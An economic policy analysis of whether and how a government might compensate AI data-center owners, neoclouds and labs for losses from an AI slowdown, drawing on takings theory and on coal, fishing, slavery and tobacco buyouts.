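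The value of the whole cluster falls as well. An investor who wants a 10% return and expects earnings to shrink by 30% a year would pay 37.5 for it instead of 100. But its book value might still be close to 100 because accountants spread the original cost over several years. If all the hyperscalers' equipment lost the same share of its value, paying them its $566 billion book value would give them a windfall of about $350 billion, unless they had already written it down.

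Suppose a neocloud borrowed 80 to buy the cluster. At a market price of 37.5, the lenders lose 42.5 and the shareholders lose everything. If the government pays 37.5 to close the cluster, it buys a restriction without covering any of those losses. Any payment above 37.5 compensates investors for a bad investment, so the excess is effectively a bailout.

The distinction is harder to apply if fear of the slowdown caused part of the fall. If the government's own plans caused 20 of the 62.5 that the cluster lost, an owner could reasonably ask for 57.5. That share is hard to estimate from November's market, because investors were worrying about elections, debt and interest rates at the same time.

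The pressure in autumn 2026 came largely from the cost of borrowing. Yields on long-term US government bonds had reached levels not seen since 2002, and the News International reports that the bond market had in effect closed to neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nscale. Demand was less of a problem, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google all reported faster cloud growth.

Expensive credit also lowers the fair price, though less than weak demand does in this example. If investors require a 15% return instead of 10%, the cluster is worth 89 instead of 100. A building that brings in a steady income for 20 years would lose about a quarter of its value from the same change. A hyperscaler that can pay for its chips from other income could wait for rates to fall, while a neocloud that can't renew its loans might have to sell immediately. A buyout offered during a credit squeeze would therefore attract the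 neoclouds first, and much of the money would go to their lenders.

### The comparison with Germany's coal payments

Germany agreed to pay RWE and LEAG up to €4.35 billion to end lignite power, spread over about 15 years under the original contracts. That maximum, which excludes the cost of the hard-coal auctions, was about 0.13% of Germany's annual GDP at the time (roughly €3.4 trillion).

US GDP is roughly $32 trillion. A construction freeze at $102 billion would cost 0.3% of that, and a year of idle chips 0.7%. Paying the full $1.0 trillion balance would cost about 3.1%. As a share of GDP, that is almost 25 times Germany's lignite payments. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at early December prices would cost nearly 9%.

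Much of the difference comes from the age of the assets. Most of RWE's lignite units had little or no book value left, whereas the AI owners bought almost everything in this estimate within the past two years. If the government banned new purchases at the end of 2026 and let owners use their existing chips for two more years, depreciation would reduce the equipment's book value from $566 billion to about $293 billion.

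## Would the promise of compensation cause more building?

A government promise to cover AI owners' losses from a slowdown would probably create moral hazard and lead to more data centers. Economists have made this argument about land, tax breaks and dangerous products since the 1980s, but the evidence that companies behave this way is weaker than the theory.

Suppose a data center costs 100 and returns 130 without a slowdown or 20 with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 40%. The expected return is 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 20 = 86, so the company doesn't build. If the slowdown would be justified, not building is also the right decision for society, because the project would use up 100 to produce 86 on average.

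Now suppose the government promises to top up the company's return in the bad outcome from 20 to 100. The company's expected return is then 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 100 = 118, so it builds. It gains 18 on average, while taxpayers lose an average of 32 because they have a 40% chance of paying 80. Society is still 14 worse off on average, but the company no longer bears that loss.

Without compensation, the company would build only if it put the chance of a slowdown below about 27%. With the full top-up, it would build even at 90%, since at worst it would get its money back.

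The company builds only if the government promises to cover more than 35 of the 80 lost. Its expected return is 14 short of the cost, and the chance of payment is 40%, so the break-even top-up is 14 ÷ 0.4 = 35.

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro made this argument in *The Taking of Land* (1984) about land that the government might take for a public project. They found that if the government's decision doesn't depend on how owners use their land, paying them nothing is efficient and paying them in full isn't. Kaplow extended the argument to changes in government policy generally in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). Adler writes in *Legal Transitions* that Kaplow's article overturned the conventional wisdom on the subject.

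In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) compares a change in policy to a flood. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the gains in dry years while the government covers their flood losses. Kaplow applies the same reasoning to products that the government bans after learning they are harmful. Companies that expect to bear the loss will invest less in products that might turn out to be dangerous. Likewise, an AI developer that expected no compensation would have a reason to consider, before ordering chips, whether its next model might provoke a ban.

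Owners might want compensation because they dislike risk. Kaplow replies that large companies with many shareholders can bear this risk easily, and that smaller ones can buy insurance. Unlike free compensation, insurance requires the owner to pay a premium. In the example, a policy with a 40% chance of paying 80 should cost 32. An owner who bought it would expect 118 − 32 = 86 and still wouldn't build.

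Neoclouds with heavy debts may struggle to find insurance against a slowdown, partly because AI companies know more than insurers about the dangers of their own models. Kaplow suggests compulsory insurance for cases like this, since the owner would still pay for the risk.

Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the theory and argues that the compensation rule doesn't affect how much landowners invest. But the landowners in Miceli's analysis also decide how much land the government may acquire. With AI, a few companies would receive the money while the whole country decided and paid, so the result probably doesn't apply.

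### The replies to Blume and Kaplow

The legal scholar Frank Michelman gave the classic argument for compensation in 1967. He thought a government should pay if what he called demoralization costs exceed the cost of arranging a settlement. Demoralization costs include the distress of people who lose without compensation, the distress of others who sympathize or fear the same treatment, and the production lost if people then invest less.

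Michelman's argument is strongest for a small owner who couldn't have seen the loss coming, and much weaker for a hyperscaler that kept ordering chips after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Kaplow accepts that people's distress counts if it is real, but points out that expectations depend on what governments usually do. If governments never compensated companies for losses from safety rules, fewer investors would feel cheated when they got nothing. Michelman's comparison also leaves out the extra building that payments encourage.

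Another reply is that governments regulate carelessly when someone else bears the cost. Economists call this "fiscal illusion", and Blume and colleagues concede that it may justify additional compensation. The Texas county that repealed its data center ban to protect taxpayers from liability seems to fit the theory.

Kaplow notes that a government doesn't receive the benefits of its policies. Suppose a slowdown prevents harm worth 300 and costs owners 200. If the government has to pay the 200 from its budget, but the 300 never appears in any budget, it may reject a worthwhile policy. Kaplow cites a 1979 finding that federal highway funding shifted toward states with lower compensation requirements. This suggests that a duty to pay makes governments do less, but it doesn't show that they choose better. Arizona's Proposition 207 has had a similar effect on data centers.

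The most serious worry is that the risk of an uncompensated slowdown could deter useful investment. Suppose an ordinary cloud data center costs 100 and returns 110, but investors see a 25% chance that a badly written AI law will reduce the return to 60. The expected return is then 97.5, so nobody builds the data center, even though it would have been harmless. A promise to pay the missing 50 would make it worth building. An exemption for ordinary cloud work would do the same at no cost to taxpayers, and would let the data center keep running.

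Kaplow's theory depends on the government usually being right about what it restricts. If the government bans something useful, the investment it deters is a loss. But Kaplow adds that even when a ban is a bad idea, it's better not to build equipment that the ban will make worthless.

Kaplow treats confiscation differently. A government that seizes wealth once and promises never to do it again raises money without discouraging earlier investment, but investors may not trust the government afterward. A limit on dangerous training is easier to distinguish from confiscation if the law clearly defines what the limit covers and the government doesn't profit from it.

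### Building before a ban, or building to prevent one

A government that refuses to pay can also cause extra building. Many laws exempt whatever already exists when they take effect, which lawyers call grandfathering. Companies that expect a construction freeze that would exempt existing sites have a reason to finish as many as possible before it starts.

Grandfathering can even turn a loss into a gain, because exempt owners face no new competitors. Suppose the data center in the first example would return 160 under a freeze that spared existing sites. Its expected return would be 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 160 = 142, compared with 118 under full compensation. A freeze that exempts existing sites could therefore encourage more building beforehand than a promise to pay for every loss. Developers who expect a training cap have a similar reason to start their largest runs early, if the law would let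 them keep selling the finished models.

Another reason Kaplow prefers compensation to grandfathering is that the harmful activity ends once the government has paid the owner to stop, whereas an exempt owner can carry on for years.

Owners might also build so much that a slowdown becomes unaffordable. Suppose voters would accept spending up to 500 on compensation, and each data center entitles its owner to 80. The government could pay for a slowdown if there were five data centers, for a total of 400, but not if there were ten, for a total of 800.

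This danger can arise without compensation, because a government may hesitate to impose large losses on lenders and pension funds. If heavy building reduced the chance of a slowdown from 40% to 10%, the data center's expected return would rise to 119 without any payment. According to Blume and colleagues, when owners can influence the government's decision in this way, neither full compensation nor zero compensation is generally efficient.

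Kaplow doubts that this matters much for land. A single landowner can rarely change the route of a highway by putting up a bigger building, and loses more if the highway comes anyway. The hyperscalers are in a stronger position to influence the government, since the four largest have an undepreciated balance of about $1.0 trillion. But a company that built more to deter a slowdown would bear its own losses if one came, and would share any protection with every other owner. Customer demand and competition seem enough to explain the current pace of construction, though that construction could affect the government's choices in the same way whatever the companies intended.

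### What investors expected from German coal policy

The best evidence on expectations comes from the dispute that led to Germany's lignite standby reserve. In *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations*, Sen and von Schickfus (2019) studied how German utilities' share prices reacted as the policy changed during 2015.

In March 2015 Germany's economy ministry proposed a "climate levy", an extra charge on high emissions from power plants more than 20 years old. It would have fallen mainly on lignite plants, whose owners would have received no compensation. After protests from industry and unions, the governing coalition decided in July to pay owners to move 2.7 GW of lignite capacity into a reserve instead. On August 14 the press reported that the parliament's research service thought the payments could violate EU rules on state aid, and on September 14 the European Commission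 said it was considering a formal procedure.

Sen and von Schickfus predicted each company's normal returns from the movement of the German stock market, using the 90 trading days before the study period. They then compared the prediction with actual returns over the five trading days around each announcement. The table shows the average difference for the two affected companies.

| News | RWE | E.ON |
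|---|---|---|
| Levy without compensation | +1.2% | +1.1% |
| Reserve with compensation | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Doubts about the compensation | −10.2% | −7.2% |

Only the estimate in the last row is statistically distinguishable from zero. Sen and von Schickfus estimate that the levy would have reduced RWE's profits by 18%, yet RWE's shares didn't fall when the ministry proposed it. They conclude that investors already expected the government to compensate the owners.

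Trading in German electricity futures jumped on the day news of the levy broke, which suggests that investors hadn't missed it. It is harder to rule out that they may have expected industry to defeat the levy, and then worried in September that it would return. Either way, they didn't expect the owners to bear the loss.

The size of the reaction is less certain than its direction. Sen and von Schickfus describe their most conservative estimate as a fall of over 20%, but in their main results only E.ON's 22% fall around the September announcement was that large. RWE's shares fell 15%. This is odd, because older lignite plants made up only 8% of E.ON's generating capacity and 31% of RWE's.

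News about nuclear plants may also have affected E.ON's shares. Four days before the September announcement, the press reported a study which found that energy companies hadn't set aside enough money to close their nuclear plants, and E.ON depended more on nuclear power than RWE did. To check for this, Sen and von Schickfus used EnBW as a comparison, a utility with nuclear plants but no lignite plants old enough for the levy. Its shares hardly reacted, but public bodies own almost all of EnBW, so the few shares that are traded may respond slowly to news. RWE's fall in August is also considerably smaller after adjusting for the disappointing earnings it published a day earlier.

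The study therefore supports the first half of the argument, that investors can come to expect compensation before a government has promised any. It doesn't test whether the companies built or kept more plants as a result. For AI, the sell-off after the November midterms suggests that investors didn't expect a government to cover all their losses, although many companies in the index would never have qualified for a buyout.

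### Evidence from fishing boats and oil

Fishing buybacks offer more direct evidence of how owners behave. Governments have often bought boats or fishing permits to protect fish stocks, and owners can respond by buying new boats. Suppose a boat costs 100 and will earn 90 over its life. If a buyer sees an even chance of selling it to the government for 30 at the end, the expected return rises to 105 and the boat becomes worth buying.

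The fisheries researchers Colin Clark, Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila warned in 2005 that buybacks can lead to more investment in boats if fishers expect them. Their result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many extra boats people bought. Reinvestment is easier to observe. The US General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs, reported in 2000 that American buybacks were achieving less because other fishermen were entering the fisheries. Buying chips would have the same problem, because chips are as replaceable as boats.

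*Exit Incentives for Carbon Emissive Firms* (2025) presents a mathematical model of paying polluting companies to close and applies it to the oil market. In the model, a regulator offers every company the same payment per unit of market share, and each company decides when to accept. If there is only one company, the regulator has to pay all the profit that company would have made by staying open forever.

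With two companies, the less profitable one can demand more than its future profits are worth, because it could wait for the higher payment needed to close its rival. Suppose its future profits are worth 50, but the regulator will have to offer 90 next year to close the rival. At a 10% discount rate, 90 next year is worth about 82 today, so the less profitable company won't accept 50 to close now.

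The model starts with existing companies and doesn't let new ones enter, so it can't show whether payments cause more building. But it suggests that a uniform offer could give some owners a large windfall. If outsiders could predict that windfall, they would have a reason to build.

### Terms that would limit the extra building

The simplest protection is a cut-off date, after which new purchases don't qualify for payment. On the previous section's assumptions, assets bought in 2025 make up about $324 billion, or one-third, of the four largest hyperscalers' balance at the end of 2026. A cut-off date of January 1, 2026 would exclude the rest.

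Setting a future cutoff date for compensation would cause a rush of orders, so the government would have to announce the cutoff without warning or backdate it. Companies that had ordered chips before the cutoff but hadn't received them would then press the government to move it. If the government did, companies would expect it to do so again.

A cut-off date can also apply to the restriction itself, with lighter rules for sites built before that date. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, points out that a new rule can bring smaller benefits when people have already spent money complying with the old one. If an older data center already has expensive safety equipment, replacing that equipment may not be worth the cost. But lighter rules for existing sites bring back the rush to build before the date.

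Basing payment on depreciated cost stops owners from claiming the profits they hoped to make. It does little to discourage building, because the book value of a new data center is close to its full cost. In the first example, this rule gives the company the same top-up to 100 that led it to build. The rule also rewards waste, because a company that spends 140 on a site receives more than one that could have built it for 100.

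Partial cover more directly affects the decision to build, but the right share depends on how likely a slowdown is. The table repeats the first example with different probabilities of a slowdown.

| Chance of a slowdown | Expected return without payment | Break-even top-up | Share of the 80 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97 | 10 | 13% |
| 40% | 86 | 35 | 44% |
| 50% | 75 | 50 | 63% |
| 60% | 64 | 60 | 75% |

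If the government covers 40% of the loss, or 32, the company won't build when the chance of a slowdown is 40%. It will still build when the chance is 30%, even though the project loses money on average before compensation. Partial cover therefore leads to fewer bad projects than full cover but doesn't eliminate them, and owners with different forecasts will respond differently to the same offer.

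Kaplow adds that owners can buy private cover for any loss the government doesn't cover. If the government covers half the loss and a chipmaker guarantees the other half, the chipmaker will charge only for its own half, so nobody involved in the project has to consider the half that taxpayers cover.

Payments that decline over time suit chips, but the decline has to follow the calendar rather than the age of each chip. Otherwise, an owner could qualify for the full payment again by buying new chips. Even a fixed schedule makes building early more attractive than building late, so it works best with a cut-off date.

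A falling offer may also fail to persuade anyone to close. In *Exit Incentives for Carbon Emissive Firms*, the payment can't fall over time, because the more profitable companies leave last and need more money. That model assumes that profits grow on average, which may not be true of old chips. Germany backed its falling payments for hard coal with a threat to close plants without compensation. A reverse auction also can't undo investments that owners made because they expected one.

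A ban on reinvestment would stop recipients from spending the payment itself on new data centers, but they could still build with other money. A hyperscaler could use the payment to buy back its own shares and spend its other income on a data center abroad. The government could prohibit the company from building any new AI capacity, whatever the source of the money, but its shareholders and lenders could still invest in its competitors.

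Steering the money might work better than banning its use. According to Srivastav and Zaehringer, Chile offered owners of coal plants an incentive to scrap them and take a loan to build renewable energy. A similar scheme for AI could help owners convert their sites to ordinary cloud work, though they might have done some of this anyway.

Charging companies for the cover in advance would solve more of the problem than any of these terms. A company that wanted protection would pay a premium for each data center it built, as it would for insurance. But the government would have to estimate the chance of a slowdown that it controls. If the true chance were 40% and the government charged as if it were 20%, the premium would be 16 instead of 32. The company would then expect 102 and build.

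### Why a promise never to pay is hard to keep

If expecting compensation encourages companies to build, a government could promise never to pay. That promise can discourage building beforehand, but once the data centers exist, refusing to pay can no longer prevent them, while paying might save lenders from bankruptcy or quickly end the companies' opposition. A government that thinks only about the present will then want to break its promise.

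Investors know that a government may pay compensation even after saying it won't. Kaplow gives the example of a government that says it won't provide disaster relief, to encourage people to take precautions, then helps them anyway when disaster comes. After it does this once or twice, people stop believing it. Sen and von Schickfus call compensation "almost a self-fulfilling prophecy". If investors expect payment, they don't mark down risky assets in advance, so a refusal would cause a larger shock, and the government may pay to avoid it.

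A government's promise not to pay compensation may fail to prevent extra building even if investors half believe it. Suppose the company in the first example thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will give in and pay the full 80. Its expected payment in a slowdown is then 40, which is above the break-even top-up of 35. This raises its overall expected return to 102, so the company builds.

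AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* calls on the US government to make clear that it won't tolerate a bailout of the industry. The group also argues that a bailout has already begun, citing federal investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centers and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers. Much of this support is subsidy rather than bailout, but it still gives investors reason to doubt that the government would let large AI companies collapse.

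Owners may also doubt a promise to pay. Hagen, Jaakkola and Vogt, in *The Interplay Between Expectations and Climate Policy*, argue that ambitious climate policy changes which industries have political influence, so later governments may have no interest in paying what earlier ones promised. If a slowdown shrank the AI companies, it would also weaken the lobby for paying them. Owners would therefore want their money early, or a contract they could enforce in court.

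A promise not to pay is hard to enforce in court, because hardly anyone could sue the government for paying. The government can make the promise easier to keep by limiting the damage that refusing to pay would cause. It could require owners to carry insurance or hold reserves against a slowdown, and it could act before the undepreciated value of their assets grows much further. A promise to pay only for assets bought before a fixed date might also be more believable than a promise to pay nobody.

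## Does paying incumbents make a slowdown politically possible?

A government might pay for a slowdown it couldn't get any other way, even if the prospect of payment leads to some extra building. Britain paid slave owners when it abolished slavery, and many countries have paid to end coal power, though the owners' position was often weakening for other reasons too. For AI in the United States, the main obstacle to a slowdown at the end of 2026 is the president rather than the owners, and some leading supporters of one oppose giving AI companies public money.

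### Why losers can stop a reform that helps most people

Concentrated losses aren't the only reason why good reforms fail. Economists have added two more.

In 1991 Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed that a majority can reject a reform that would benefit a majority, because people don't know in advance whether they will win or lose. For example, a trade association of ten data-center companies might vote on whether to oppose a construction freeze. The freeze would make computing scarce, so six companies would gain 30 each, while four would lose 35 each on unfinished sites, for a net gain of 40. But only three companies are sure they will gain. The other seven know only that three of them will gain 30 and four will lose 35, so each expects to lose about 7 on average. These seven therefore vote to oppose the freeze, although six of the ten companies would want to keep it once it was in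 force.

Promising to compensate the companies that turn out to lose could change the vote. If each of these four companies received 12.5, the seven uncertain companies would expect to break even. The total cost would be 50, compared with 140 for full compensation.

Such a promise works only if people believe it. Avinash Dixit and John Londregan argued in 1995 that one reason governments prop up declining industries, instead of paying workers to leave them, is that workers doubt the payments would continue. Politicians direct money to groups that can help them win elections. Workers who leave a declining industry scatter into other jobs and lose their influence as a group, so a later government has little reason to keep paying them. If workers foresee this, they stay where they are and demand protection for the industry.

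AI companies would want their money early for the same reason. But if the government paid everything at once, a company could spend the money on a campaign to repeal the restriction. Both risks would be smaller if the government paid yearly under an enforceable contract and the payments stopped when the restriction ended.

### The smallest payment an owner would accept

What an owner will accept depends on its chance of defeating the policy without a deal. Let L be the owner's loss if the policy passes, b the chance that fighting stops it, and c the cost of the fight. An owner who fights pays c and still loses L with probability 1 − b, for an expected loss of c + (1 − b)L. An owner who accepts a payment P and lets the policy pass loses L − P. Accepting is at least as good as fighting if

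P ≥ bL − c

If the owner would lose 100, has a 30% chance of stopping the policy and would spend 5 on the fight, the smallest acceptable payment is 30 − 5 = 25. The owner then expects to lose 75 whether it fights or takes the payment.

| Chance of stopping the policy | Smallest acceptable payment |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 30% | 25 |
| 60% | 55 |
| 100% | 95 |

An owner with less than a 5% chance of winning wouldn't fight, so the government could pay them nothing. Even an owner who is certain to win should accept 95, because the deal saves them the cost of fighting.

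The price of owners' acceptance rises sharply if they act together. Suppose five owners would each lose 100 under the policy, and each can spend 5 on lobbying to raise the chance of stopping it by 6 percentage points. An owner acting alone would expect to save 6, for a net gain of 1, and so would accept a payment of 1 not to lobby. Five separate deals would therefore cost 5. A trade association would count the savings of all five members. It could spend 25 for a 30% chance of preventing their combined loss of 500. That is an expected saving of 150, so it would demand 125. Real owners would try to coordinate, but a government has good reason to avoid negotiating with the whole industry at once.

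A deal can be worth more to the public than it costs. If the policy is worth 300 to everyone else, removing a 30% chance of defeat is worth 90, while satisfying the single owner costs 25. But payment can also drive supporters away. If a buyout ended the owner's opposition but angered enough legislators to give the bill a 40% chance of failing, it would lower the bill's chance of passing from 70% to 60%.

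It is also hard to ensure that an owner stops fighting the slowdown. Germany's coal and nuclear companies gave up their right to sue, and a court can enforce that waiver. The US government probably couldn't enforce a promise not to lobby, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government.

### How countries have paid to end coal power

*Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) examined 43 countries that had set a date for ending coal power. Of these, 23 planned to compensate companies, workers or regions. Together with South Africa, which had a compensation plan but no end date, they planned to spend about $209 billion (range $163 billion to $258 billion).

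Nacke and colleagues found that every country with a large coal fleet (at least 20 GW) and an ambitious plan (one that would avoid at least 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide) was paying. The 20 countries that paid nothing had smaller fleets and little or no coal mining.

Nacke and colleagues conclude that compensation is essential for a large, rapid phase-out, but their data show only a correlation between the two. A government that closes more plants harms more people, so it has more losses to compensate whether or not it needs their consent. No country in the comparison tried a large, rapid phase-out without paying compensation, so nobody knows whether one would have failed.

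Most of the money wasn't for plant owners. Some of it came through international partnerships that hadn't yet allocated their funds. Of the rest, about 65% was for regional development, 23% for power and mining companies, and 6% for unemployment benefits and retraining. Germany's package was worth about $66 billion, of which only €4.35 billion was for lignite companies.

No country planned to spend more than 0.1% of its GDP a year from its own budget. Nacke and colleagues suggest that this may be a political ceiling, though it may also reflect how little old coal plants are worth. For the United States, 0.1% of GDP is about $32 billion a year. A construction freeze, estimated at $102 billion, would fit under that limit if the government spread the payments over four years. A training cap, at $57 billion a year, would cost nearly twice the limit, and idling every chip would cost about seven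 times as much.

Evidence on how voters react comes from Spain. In October 2018 the governing Socialist Party agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. The government promised €250 million by 2027 for the affected areas, where about 1,677 miners and subcontractors would lose their jobs. Miners who were over 48 or had worked for 25 years could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year of service, and retraining.

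Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces. The gap in Socialist support between the two groups had been steady across four elections from 2008 to 2016. In the April 2019 election, the party's vote share rose about 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. The gain was small, but earlier studies had found that voters punish a government when local jobs disappear. Bolet and colleagues think the unions were largely responsible, because they supported the agreement and held local meetings to explain it.

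The Spanish mines were a relatively easy case because the industry was tiny and depended on subsidies, and EU rules already required uncompetitive subsidized mines to close by the end of 2018. AI companies are growing and have much more to defend. The study measured votes in mining towns, so it can't show whether paying the mines' owners helped.

Surveys have the same gap. *Creating Climate Coalitions* (Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley, 2022) asked people in the United States and India how their governments should divide the money raised by higher energy prices among fossil-fuel workers, green energy, protection against climate damage, and equal rebates for everyone. When the policy cost each household $64 a month, Americans in a national sample of 3,702 gave about 22% to the workers, 34% to green energy and 29% to rebates. People in American coal regions gave the workers 35%. In India, the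 workers' share was 26% in the national sample and 32% in coal regions.

The surveys suggest that even people with no personal stake in the industry will share money with workers who lose their jobs. Plant owners weren't one of the choices, so the surveys don't show whether people would do the same for shareholders.

### Slave owners in 1833 and tobacco growers in 2004

When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the owners, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. The government had first proposed a £15 million loan, but planters and merchants with interests in the Caribbean pressed for more and got a grant instead. The roughly 800,000 freed people received nothing, and most had to work unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices," for up to 45 hours a week, until 1838. The government borrowed £15 million of the money from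 a group led by the bankers Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and British taxpayers finished repaying the debt in 2015.

Payment helped win the consent of owners and their allies in Parliament, who had resisted abolition for decades. But their position was weakening. A large rebellion in Jamaica at the end of 1831 had made slavery look harder to maintain, and the Reform Act of 1832 had abolished many of the seats that defenders of slavery relied on. This may help explain why the owners settled for less than half the market price of the people they had enslaved.

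Offering to pay people doesn't always win their consent. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered federal funds to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they gradually abolished slavery, and none of them accepted. Their leaders may have thought they could keep slavery if they refused.

The US tobacco buyout of 2004 was less troubling morally, but it also left people out, since hired farmworkers got nothing. Since the 1930s, the government had supported tobacco prices by limiting how much farmers could sell. The rights to sell, called quotas, became valuable, and many owners rented theirs to other farmers. Congress abolished the quotas and paid their owners $7 per pound and active growers $3 per pound, in ten yearly installments. A compulsory levy on tobacco manufacturers and importers covered the cost of up to about $10.1 billion.

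The buyout ended a legal privilege, but farmers could take the money and still plant as much tobacco as they liked. Many small growers did quit, and the number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007.

Public health advocates had wanted the buyout to come with new powers for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco. The Senate voted 78 to 15 in July 2004 to combine the two, but the final law kept the payments and dropped the regulation, which Congress didn't pass until 2009.

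An AI buyout could end up paying data-center owners without restricting them. The Senate can pass some budget bills with a simple majority, while most regulation needs 60 votes, so Congress might find it easier to approve the payments than the restrictions. To prevent this, the law could allow payments only while the restrictions are in force.

### Cheaper ways to weaken the opposition

Srivastav and Rafaty warn that a government that relies on compensation alone may pay owners far too much. Owners who already plan to close their facilities have an incentive to pretend otherwise, so that they get paid for closing. Srivastav and Rafaty therefore suggest combining payment with lawsuits, public pressure or new institutions.

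These methods can lower the price of a deal. In the example with a loss of 100, public pressure that cut the owner's chance of winning from 30% to 10% would reduce the smallest acceptable payment from 25 to 5. Better alternatives to the restricted activity would also lower that payment by reducing the owner's loss.

Pressure can sometimes replace payment. Srivastav and Rafaty credit the Beyond Coal campaign, run by the Sierra Club and Bloomberg Philanthropies, with retiring 349 of 530 US coal plants through litigation and public awareness. They probably give the campaign too much credit, since cheap natural gas was also closing coal plants. Britain closed its last coal plant in 2024, largely because a carbon tax had made coal uncompetitive.

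A government can also help companies that would gain from the policy. In the late 1990s, Denmark's new government abandoned several commitments to renewable energy. Vestas, the country's largest maker of wind turbines, threatened to leave and take its suppliers with it, and the government restored much of the support. Similarly, a slowdown that required outside audits would create auditing firms with a reason to defend it. Owners of finished data centers might defend a construction freeze if it raised their rents.

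It usually makes sense to apply pressure before offering money. The Climate Leadership Council did the opposite, and in 2019 it dropped the protection from lawsuits that it had offered oil companies. The main argument for paying early is speed. Campaigns and new industries can take decades to weaken incumbents, and a government that expects dangerous AI within a few years can't wait that long.

### Who would try to stop an AI slowdown?

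Several heads of AI laboratories have already called for a slowdown, so the payments could go to laboratories that would have accepted one anyway. A common limit also hurts a laboratory less than slowing down alone, because its rivals can't overtake it. But a laboratory that supports slower progress in general could still fight a strict cap if its investors had paid for rapid growth.

Nvidia has more reason to resist, since any slowdown that reduced demand for chips would cost it future sales, and a buyout of existing chips wouldn't cover that loss. The company has also had influence with the president. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. When Huang resigned over a scandal in November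 2026, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to bring him back.

Nvidia's closeness to the administration could become a weakness. Democrats have promised to investigate both the administration and Nvidia's leadership, and the company has been looking for Democratic lobbyists.

Neoclouds would probably fight any slowdown that reduced their income, because they have debts to repay. If a neocloud is already close to default, its shareholders have little left to lose, and a payment would mainly have to satisfy its lenders. Some lenders might accept a low offer if they expected to recover even less in bankruptcy. But paying these lenders would look more like a bailout than paying any other possible recipient.

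Winning over all these companies wouldn't be enough if the president vetoed the law. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, a critical opinion piece by Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, reports that Trump has said his administration won't allow "robust regulation" of AI. Owners who expect a veto have little reason to accept much less than their full loss. By a central estimate, a training cap would cost hyperscalers $57 billion a year. Ignoring lobbying costs, they should accept about $17 billion a year if together they had a 30% chance of stopping the cap, but would want the full $57 billion if they were sure of a veto.

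Even then, a promise to stay neutral would achieve nothing, because the veto would remain. The owners would have to persuade Trump to sign.

### The midterms and the dispute over bailouts

The November 3 elections strengthened supporters of AI regulation but did not give them enough votes to override a veto. Democrats will have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

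More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Mollman reported that voters backed some restriction on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These results are a strong sign of discontent, but people can object to a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having a view on how fast AI developers should train new models.

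Some Republicans are open to a law narrower than a training cap. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, as hoping for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk." A new House caucus on AI safety also has a Republican co-chair, but neither Cruz's statement nor the caucus amounts to support for a training cap.

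Democrats haven't settled on a plan either. On December 1 their senators re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports one. WFTV lists data-center rules, safety standards, and more monitoring and research among the party's possible priorities.

Some of the strongest supporters of a slowdown are campaigning against public money for AI companies. Greg Casar, who introduced the House version of the superintelligence ban, drafted a resolution against AI bailouts with Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. The resolution would be nonbinding, but Casar wants a vote on it early in the new Congress, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. In the Senate, Adam Schiff has urged Congress to refuse bailouts and plans a resolution too, according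 to *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (Charles, 2026). Bernie Sanders, who introduced both slowdown bills in the Senate, has also rejected a bailout.

The draft by Casar (2026) opposes emergency loans, debt guarantees and other special help for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms exposed to them. It calls for insolvent AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, in a way that supports workers and gives priority to pension and retirement funds. Read literally, the draft wouldn't rule out paying a healthy hyperscaler to idle its chips, but it could rule out a payment that rescued an insolvent neocloud, even if the company closed some of its data centers in return.

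Casar went further than the draft resolution when he told *The American Prospect* that "we shouldn't be trying to make them whole." Compensation is an attempt to do that, at least in part, so a slowdown that included a buyout could lose Casar, one of its main sponsors.

Many conservatives dislike corporate rescues as well. In September 2008, House Republicans voted 133 to 65 against the first version of the bank bailout. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI. A Republican who opposes both regulation and rescues would have two reasons to vote against a buyout.

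Supporters could explain that a buyout, unlike a bailout, pays for a closure, but many voters probably wouldn't accept the distinction. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call a permitting bill a "covert bailout" because it would help AI companies build data centers, although it pays them nothing directly. Critics who call a permitting change a bailout would surely say the same of a $100 billion payment to data-center owners.

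The terms of the deal could help distinguish it from a bailout. The government could pay only after inspectors confirm that the chips are off, and exclude companies that were insolvent before the slowdown was announced. A levy on the industry, like the one that funded the tobacco buyout, would answer the complaint that taxpayers are covering the cost. These terms might win over some moderates, but they would be less likely to persuade people who object to paying wealthy shareholders at all.

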